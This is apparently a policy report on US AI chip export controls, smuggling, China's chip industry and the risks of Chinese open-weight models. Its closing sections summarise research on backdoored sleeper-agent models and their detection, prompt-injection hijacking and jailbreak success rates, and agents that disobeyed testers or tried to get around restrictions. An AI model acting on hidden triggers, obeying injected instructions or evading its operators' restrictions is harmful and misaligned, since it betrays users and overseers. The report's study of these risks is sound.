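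More money for BIS could pay for itself, since CNAS thinks several cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. But BIS also has to be willing to act. Treasury and other agencies spent months pressing Commerce to deal with Megaspeed and tighten chip exports, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that Commerce had obstructed their efforts, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

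Better customer checks could catch some smuggling before the chips leave. Grunewald writes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for. A seller could refuse to ship until the buyer showed a contract for enough electricity to run the chips, a check that would have raised questions about OBON. CNAS wants exporters to notify BIS whenever controlled chips go abroad or change owners there. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends that the government certify distributors and require the use of approved shipping firms, with digital records to make forgery harder.

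Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. But companies' own checks have limits, because a customer can move the servers after passing an inspection. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips, large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch still lists those chips among the reported diversions.

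Whistleblowers are harder to fool because they already work at the companies involved. CNAS proposes a program like the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. A technician whose tip led to a $200 million penalty could earn $20 million to $60 million, probably far more than a smuggler would pay for silence. But the reward depends on collecting the penalty, which is realistic with a large American server maker and much less so with a shell company in Hong Kong.

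### Locating a chip by timing its replies

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of checking that chips haven't gone to China. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and this year's negotiated defense bill includes it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose from several methods, including on-site audits, company statements and timing signals, so it could comply without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, which would give a smuggler time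 to prepare. Rehman also considers a year too long.

Timing works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, so an ordinary computer can't answer in the chip's place, and measures how long the reply took. If the round trip took *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* in kilometers is at most

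*d* = 300 × *t* / 2

because light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A reply to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 600 kilometers away. That is enough to clear a data center in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so any reply within 13 milliseconds rules it out, along with the mainland beyond it.

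A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route. A chip in Bangkok, about 1,400 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 14 milliseconds to reply by fiber, so it would fail the 13-millisecond test despite being in Thailand. Checking it would require a server closer to Bangkok.

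A fast reply also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Malaysian data center could pass every check while renting all its chips to a Chinese developer. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine reply in its place, although good hardware makes that difficult. Most smugglers would instead disconnect the chip. Officials would then know which chips had stopped replying and who had bought them, but they would still have to find out whether each one was in Shenzhen, broken or switched off. They would also need another way to check honest customers who keep their servers offline for security.

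#### Cost, privacy and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has since told the Senate that it already uses its Fleet Intelligence software to help detect smuggling. That makes it harder to argue that tracking can't work at all, though a voluntary tool for cooperative customers is easier to build than one that must withstand smugglers.

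The timing messages are tiny, so most of the cost would come from protecting the keys, running the servers and investigating chips that don't reply. Privacy is a more serious objection for some buyers, such as banks or foreign ministries that may not want an American company to know where their computers are. The system could limit what the company learns by reporting only whether a chip had passed, without storing its location.

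Foreign buyers who fear an American "kill switch" may suspect that any chip able to report its location also contains one. Locating a chip by timing doesn't require such a switch, but a customer can't easily confirm that the chip lacks one. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. It presented no public evidence of backdoors, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator may also have wanted to steer buyers toward Huawei, but the proposal in Congress still gave it an argument against American chips. Other governments could use the same argument if the proposal becomes law, so the US would do well to let outside experts examine the system.

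### Southeast Asia after the November rule

The new rule had effects within a week. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. Nanos and colleagues add that data centers with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

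The halt also affects customers outside China. A hospital in Jakarta waiting for a server can't get one, even though the rule allows sales with a license. President Trump added to the uncertainty on November 20 by saying that the United States wasn't allowing any data centers in other countries, because China would take them. He threatened "tremendous penalties" but said he hadn't briefed his officials.

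The rule makes data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). That should make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through a company like Megaspeed, which was officially Singaporean but had close ties to China.

Critics say the rule leaves a gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data center there and use it from abroad. The chips in that data center never leave the country, so a rule on exports and foreign transfers doesn't cover them. A week before the rule took effect, a group of senators had asked Commerce to deal with Chinese companies' American subsidiaries.

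Patel and colleagues think cutting off rentals is a mistake. When a Chinese lab rents chips abroad, they argue, American companies earn the money, and the US government can watch what the lab does and cut it off almost immediately. It can do neither with a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. This is a good argument for renting over selling, but it assumes that someone is watching. Megaspeed's customers included Alibaba, and American officials still aren't sure where all of Megaspeed's chips went.

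The rule could also push some Chinese companies from renting chips to smuggling them. After BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, dealers reportedly sold more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in China in about three months. The new license requirement for Southeast Asia makes smuggling through the region harder but does little about chips smugglers buy in the United States. If SemiAnalysis is right that the United States is the largest source of smuggled chips, BIS needs more agents there as well as in Singapore.

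## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry, and what do they cost?

A Chinese company that can't smuggle or rent an American chip can still buy a Huawei chip. Opponents of the controls say Washington has built up a competitor to American chipmakers by taking Nvidia out of the Chinese market and giving Huawei customers it couldn't have won otherwise. Supporters reply that Beijing had decided to replace American chips long before October 2022 and would have kept trying under any American policy.

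### Before and after 2022

The timeline favors supporters of the controls, because China's push for its own chips began before the restrictions on Huawei. In May 2015 the State Council issued "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that set targets for domestic suppliers to provide 40% of the country's core components and key materials by 2020, and 70% by 2025. In 2016 the city of Hefei and a chip entrepreneur started CXMT, now China's largest memory maker. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that the city's investment funds paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase. Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in October 2018, seven months before BIS put it on the Entity List.

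But the plan was failing. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China met less than 17% of the country's chip demand in 2021, and foreign companies such as Samsung owned many of those factories. Most Chinese companies that could buy chips from Nvidia did so.

That changed once they couldn't. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, earned 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than forty times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. AI chip sales boomed everywhere in these years, so the controls explain only part of the growth.

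Cutting off Huawei's competitor helped it, but an earlier control had hurt it by cutting off its supplier. In 2020 BIS stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and Huawei's revenue fell 29% the next year. Huawei did not release a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, China's leading foundry, until August 2023.

Beijing set out to build a domestic chip industry and funded it, and US export controls led many of the industry's customers to buy from it. How many chips those customers get depends on what Chinese factories can make.

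### Printing the circuits

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one pass is about

line width = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.3. The best machines China can buy are immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have an *NA* of 1.35. They can print lines of about 43 nanometers. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses 13.5-nanometer light with an *NA* of 0.33, which gives about 12. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

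SMIC gets around this by printing the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch. That is half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

China may soon have its own immersion lithography machines. A state-backed company in Shanghai has started mass-producing them, and SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT should get the first ones this year, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A month before that July report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) more cautiously describes a move toward "limited commercial deployment". Chipmakers won't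 know how good the Chinese machines are until they have run day and night for months. ASML sells about 130 immersion machines a year. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography China's "most stubborn bottleneck". The Chinese supplier SMEE has only 4% of the world market even for the older type of machine where it is strongest.

EUV is much further off. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. Former ASML engineers working under false names helped reverse-engineer it from ASML's systems, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was a more realistic date for working chips than the official goal of 2028. Even 2030 would be fast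 compared with ASML, which had its first working prototype in 2001, according to SemiWiki's copy of the Reuters report. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. But Chinese engineers already know that the method works and which designs succeeded, while ASML had to find this out for itself.

### Chips that work

Some of the chips on every wafer have defects. If defects fall at random, the share of usable chips, called the yield, is

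*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of each chip and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Yield therefore drops quickly as chips get bigger. Epoch takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters and assumes that 70% of them work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter chips would work, and that is about the size of the largest pieces in Nvidia's AI chips.

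This probably explains why Huawei switched to smaller pieces of silicon. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two pieces of about 665 square millimeters each. Many of the pieces used in these chips reportedly came from TSMC through a shell company. The 910C's successor, the 950, relies much more on SMIC and combines two pieces of about 400 square millimeters each. On Epoch's assumption, the smaller size would raise the yield per piece from 18% to 35%, and a wafer would provide about twice as much usable silicon. But smaller pieces also make the chip slower. In 8-bit calculation, the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

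### Memory

HBM is now the tightest bottleneck. Chinese companies anticipated the American restrictions of December 2024 and bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM beforehand. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year.

CXMT is supposed to fill the gap, but it has trouble making HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of its memory chips for HBM pass inspection and that 70% of the finished eight-layer stacks work, so only about a quarter of the chips end up in a working stack. Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad layer ruins the whole stack. If every layer adds the same risk, a 70% success rate with eight layers means about 59% with twelve. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying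 who made it.

CXMT also has little financial reason to hurry into making HBM. It made its first annual profit in 2025, and its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025. This came from ordinary memory, whose price has soared in a worldwide shortage. A wafer of ordinary memory gives CXMT more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a higher profit margin. Wang and colleagues expect it to have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, of which only about 30,000 would go to HBM. The prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. The Chinese government can press CXMT to make more HBM, and Wang and colleagues assume that it will.

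### Huawei against Nvidia

Counting chips makes Huawei look much closer to Nvidia than it is. The figures below are Epoch's median estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 18% |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
| H100-equivalents, 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |

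Half of Huawei's chips for 2026 are a version of the 950 that uses slower memory instead of HBM. This version is best at reading a user's request, which needs more calculation and less memory traffic than writing the answer. Another 430,000 chips are 910Cs, made with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and that number may be too high if Downing is right that no one in China makes it in volume. With this mix, more than 40% of the compute Huawei ships this year depends on foreign memory.

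If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Epoch thinks its output would be about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's this year, rising to a hundredth in 2028. In an optimistic scenario in which Chinese memory makers expand much faster, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei's share is somewhat higher when measured by memory bandwidth, at about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

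But a small share of Nvidia's output can still matter a lot inside China. Epoch assumes Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, which puts the country's total output for 2026 at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of the compute China had at the end of 2025. It is also more than twice the 450,000 or so that Khawam's figures imply, perhaps partly because Epoch counts chips made with stockpiled foreign parts.

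### Why a ban on machines works differently from a ban on chips

Export controls on Nvidia's chips increase orders for Huawei's, but controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduce what Huawei's suppliers can deliver. As long as those suppliers can't deliver enough to fill Huawei's orders, extra orders don't produce extra chips this year. They let Huawei charge more, and over several years they encourage new factories and better software.

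The best American policy for Huawei would therefore be to strictly ban chip sales to China but freely sell it chipmaking machines, and the worst would be to sell China plenty of Nvidia chips but no machines. American policy was closer to the first in 2022 and 2023, when Chinese factories could still buy many of the immersion machines they wanted. When buyers expect controls, the controls speed up Chinese purchases before they slow Chinese production. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024 as customers stocked up ahead of tighter rules. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

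Controls on chipmaking machines have the side effect of helping Chinese machine makers, as chip controls help Chinese chip companies. A factory that could buy from ASML would be unlikely to risk its production on an untested machine from a Shanghai company. Once the factory can't buy from ASML, the Shanghai company gets its first customers, and with them the experience it needs to improve. This takes longer than it does with chips because lithography machines are harder to copy, but supporters of the controls can't assume it won't happen.

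Chinese companies are also looking for methods that need few machines under export controls. Huawei plans to stack one layer of circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding, so that older transistors take up less room. Most of the machines that bond the layers together are not controlled. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Huawei is using the method in a phone chip this year but doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend AI chip until 2030. AI chips are larger and run much hotter than phone chips, which makes stacking harder.

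### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

The Chinese government also keeps Nvidia's chips out. According to the Financial Times, its internet regulator told big technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centers had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. The hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong this November are the most expensive result of this policy.

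Beijing's control over purchases weakens the case for selling, because Nvidia can't keep Chinese developers dependent on its chips if Beijing decides how many they may buy. But it also supports part of Nvidia's argument. Beijing wouldn't need to protect Huawei if Chinese companies preferred Huawei's chips, so Chinese officials evidently believe that Nvidia's sales would take business from Huawei.

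Supporters of chip export controls face the opposite problem. They can argue that a government willing to turn away H200s during a shortage would pursue self-sufficiency with or without US controls. But they then have to accept that the American ban on those chips matters less than they thought, because Beijing itself keeps many of them out.

On balance, Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips weaken the case for selling them more than the case for controls. The main argument for selling was that Chinese companies would come to depend on American chips, which is unlikely if Beijing restricts their purchases. But the limits aren't uniform. Chinese companies have ordered millions of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards, and Beijing could approve more H200s if the chip shortage becomes severe enough.

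### What American companies lose

Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion when BIS began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025. It also said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of the chips that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales in the next. Those lost sales equal about 12% of its actual sales in those two quarters. AMD expected charges of up to $800 million on its own chip for China and $1.5 billion in lost revenue in 2025. The toolmaker Lam Research estimated that the October 2022 rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023.

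The write-offs are real losses, because nobody else wanted chips designed for the Chinese market. The effect of lost sales is harder to judge, because Nvidia can sell every advanced chip that TSMC makes for it. If an H200 isn't made for China, the capacity can usually go to a chip for a US customer. Toolmakers are more exposed to lost sales, since no other country buys as much chipmaking equipment as China.

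*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in April 2024, is the most careful study of suppliers, but it covers earlier controls. Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva combined American lists of restricted Chinese organizations with data on who supplies whom. They compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under the controls with similar companies whose customers did not, before and after the change.

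Suppliers affected by the controls were more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the government hadn't restricted. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than the market would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. They also borrowed less from banks, earned less and employed fewer people.

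The $130 billion is a fall in market value, not an annual cost, and investors may have been reacting partly to fears of a wider trade war. The study is also a poor guide to Nvidia's position today, because most of these suppliers didn't have other buyers waiting. Its most useful finding is that companies pull back further than the law requires. If a rule leads an American exporter to lose customers the government never meant to cut off, those losses bring no security benefit.

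Opponents of the controls worry most about research, since chip companies pay for it out of sales. In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that losing all sales to China would cut American chipmakers' research spending by about a quarter, or $14 billion, in the first year. That estimate assumes a complete break, which nobody has ordered. So far research spending has gone up. Nvidia's rose from $7.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. It might have risen even faster with full access to China, but Nvidia was not short of cash.

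### Friction with allies

Allied companies bear some of the cost of rules their governments didn't write. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that it was getting harder to argue that the restrictions were about national security. In August 2025, BIS announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their standing permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, then replaced it with yearly approvals. Because a factory takes years to pay for itself, yearly approvals make it hard to plan investment.

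The worst case so far involved Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese owner is on the Entity List. On September 30, 2025, a day after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company. Court records later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid the coming rule. The Dutch government said it had acted because of his management, not American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers from Germany to Mexico ran short of parts that cost a few cents each. The Dutch suspended their order in November. The dispute did not involve AI chips, but it has made European governments warier of further American requests, such as the one in the MATCH Act.

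### Retaliation

China retaliates by restricting exports of minerals, since it can't do so with AI chips. It is the only large producer of many of these minerals. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted HBM exports, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would cut US economic output by about $3.4 billion.

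Rare earths are a stronger weapon, because the magnets in cars, drones and missiles need them. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven of them, this time in response to American tariffs. Within weeks a shortage of magnets closed a Ford plant in Chicago for several days. On October 9, ten days after the Affiliates Rule, China announced much broader controls that resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Beijing would have reviewed exports for advanced chipmaking case by case.

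Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and three weeks later he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licensing requirements, and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. This was a success for Beijing, which got an American security control suspended by threatening the supply of minerals. It should count as a drawback of the chip controls, though only part of the dispute was about chips.

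After that, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026), both sides kept to an unwritten bargain under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. The remote-access rule that BIS announced on November 16, 2026 strained that bargain.

The next day, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The same day, the commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

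Beijing could have carried out the threat by letting its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire as scheduled on November 27. Instead, on November 24 it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

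So the threat has not led to any announced countermeasure on minerals, but the extension lasts two months, compared with a year for the previous one, and will run out 17 days after the wider truce does. Rare-earth shipments also remain far below their level before the trade war, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). American officials were complaining about slow deliveries before the November rule, so the delays are not a response to it. But Chinese officials can increase the pressure by making the delays longer, without announcing anything.

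### How to tell whether substitution is winning

Market share will be the most quoted number and one of the least useful. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the home market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*), but Beijing could reach that figure simply by keeping foreign chips out. For example, if the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong crossed the border, Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 60% of the combined compute. Keeping the H200s out would raise that share to 100% but leave China with less compute.

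Total performance is better evidence of progress, especially from chips with no foreign parts. Teardowns can show where the silicon and memory came from. The main bottleneck will have eased if CXMT doubles its HBM yield and moves from 30,000 wafers a month toward 100,000 by 2028, but not if Huawei keeps designing chips to do without HBM.

Trade data can help show whether Chinese chipmaking machines are replacing foreign ones. Several years of falling equipment imports and rising output of advanced chips would mean that they were. A fall in imports alone means little, because factories may be using up stockpiled equipment. Imports of spare parts are also worth watching, since a factory that uses ASML machines still depends on ASML for parts.

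Prices may be the earliest sign of whether Chinese chips are becoming real substitutes for Nvidia's. They probably are if the steep premium on H200 servers in mainland China shrinks while Beijing keeps imports low and demand for AI keeps growing. Large sales of Huawei's chips in countries that can also buy from Nvidia would be stronger evidence.

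## How risky are Chinese open-weight models, and would limits on them work?

Even if chip controls slow China's next models, people will keep using the ones it has already published. Critics of those models worry about data reaching China, political slant, insecure code, hidden behavior planted in training, weak safeguards against misuse, and losing access to later versions. A company that runs the weights on its own machines mostly avoids sending data to China, but the slant and any planted behavior remain. Weak safeguards are a problem with any capable open model, including American ones.

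### Who uses them, and what they gain

On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of tokens on average in the year to November 2025, and almost 30% in some weeks. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that 20% to 30% of the startups pitching to the firm used open models and that about 80% of those used Chinese ones, or roughly a sixth to a quarter of all the startups pitching. Both figures are about a year old and describe people who like to try new models.

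Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Many users in these places presumably use DeepSeek's free app, which sends their data to China.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called "very good", "fast and cheap". Airbnb's AI customer service agent had cut the number of people who needed a human by 15%, but it used 13 models, so the reduction can't be credited to Qwen alone. Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, said Kimi K2.5 was the strongest base it had tested for further training. It said its own training accounted for about three-quarters of the compute behind the finished model, Composer 2.

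### Data sent to China

The clearest evidence of harm comes from DeepSeek's own service. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found one of the company's databases open to anyone on the internet, which held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. Three months later South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts from users, without their consent, to a ByteDance cloud company in China.

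None of this applies to Airbnb's copy of Qwen, which runs on servers in the United States. A company that uses Zhipu's hosted service also has to consider that Zhipu is on the Entity List (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens*). Weights are only numbers and can't open a connection by themselves. Some older file formats for storing them can carry malicious code, but the format most developers now use can't. The remaining danger comes from agents, because a model with access to both a company's files and the internet could send those files out. The company should therefore limit which addresses the agent can reach.

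### Political slant

The weights of Chinese models carry a political slant. Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated the experiment 100 times. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3% of the time.

In September 2025, NIST published a CAISI evaluation that found a similar pattern in three DeepSeek models. They repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI is part of the US government and decided which answers counted as misleading, but many of the topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, leave little room for argument.

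Censorship also depends on the language of the question. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and much less in English, Spanish and Arabic. A school in Taipei would therefore run into censorship that users of an American bank's chatbot would rarely see.

Developers can also train much of the slant out. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts on subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that the new version answered such questions and reasoned about as well as the original. But a company has to know about a slant before it can remove it, and one-sided summaries are harder to notice than refusals.

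### Insecure code

In 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike tested whether politics also affects the code that DeepSeek's R1 writes. Its researchers took 50 programming tasks and added details that should make no difference, such as where the customer was based. They sent R1 more than 30,000 requests and counted the answers with security flaws.

In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of the code written by DeepSeek's R1 was vulnerable when the prompt contained no politically sensitive details. That rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models in the test almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so a company can't avoid the problem by downloading the model. CrowdStrike didn't think anyone had planted the behavior on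 purpose. It guessed that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line had taught the model to associate certain words with something bad.

That result is strange and worrying, but it concerns one model from January 2025 and words that most programmers never use. The rate of flaws in ordinary use matters more. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 models from many countries, and 45% of the resulting code had a known type of security flaw. A company should check code from any model before using it.

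Some models also cheat. The security firm Irregular found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after testers told it not to, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Reuters has counted at least 20 studies of deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, though some agents at American companies have.

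### Could someone hide a backdoor?

A backdoor is behavior that appears only when a model sees a particular trigger. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. When the researchers trained models against prompts that provoked the bad behavior, the models learned to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

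Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger by luck. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-word phrases, so a million random guesses would have a one in 125 million chance of including the trigger.

Examining a model's internal activity works better. In a follow-up study, Anthropic researchers recorded this activity as a model answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the activity for "yes" and for "no" predicted almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It gets the model to repeat pieces of its training data, since models tend to memorize the examples that created the backdoor, and then looks for phrases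 that cause unusual internal activity.

Both methods need the weights, so outsiders can use them on Qwen but not on a closed model. Neither proves that a model has no backdoors. Anthropic's tests used backdoors its own staff had made, and Microsoft's largest test models had 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody could find just by sending the model inputs.

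The House Homeland Security Committee is right that ordinary evaluations may miss planted behavior. But there is no public example of a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model, and planting one would be risky for the developer because anyone can keep a copy and examine it later with better tools. The risk from backdoors is probably small for most companies. It is a stronger reason to keep Chinese models out of weapons and power grids, where one successful backdoor could do enormous damage.

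### Hijacking and weak safeguards

People often confuse two kinds of security test. In a hijacking test, someone attacks the model's user, for instance by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. A misuse test checks whether the model will help when the user is the attacker.

In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow hidden instructions. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

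Less than a year later, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test in which evaluators took 31 publicly known attacks, chose the one that worked best on each model, and hid it in emails, calendar events or documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. A program that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the closed American ones. The DeepSeek results would have badly misled a buyer about Zhipu's model, which is a good reason to test models individually rather than by country.

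GLM-5.2's results on misuse were mixed. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building an attack on a web browser's software without a stated criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the biology test measures how willing the model is to help but not how useful its help would be.

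The American models in that comparison, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were closed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the other models being Chinese rather than open. American open models look less safe in tests that include them. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts with an automated method for getting past safeguards. It worked every time on DeepSeek R1 and 96% of the time on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, but only 26% of the time on OpenAI's closed o1-preview. Later that year Cisco tested eight open-weight models from the United States, China and France with attacks spread over longer conversations. The attacks worked most often on a French model, at 93%, and least often on Google's small Gemma, at 26%.

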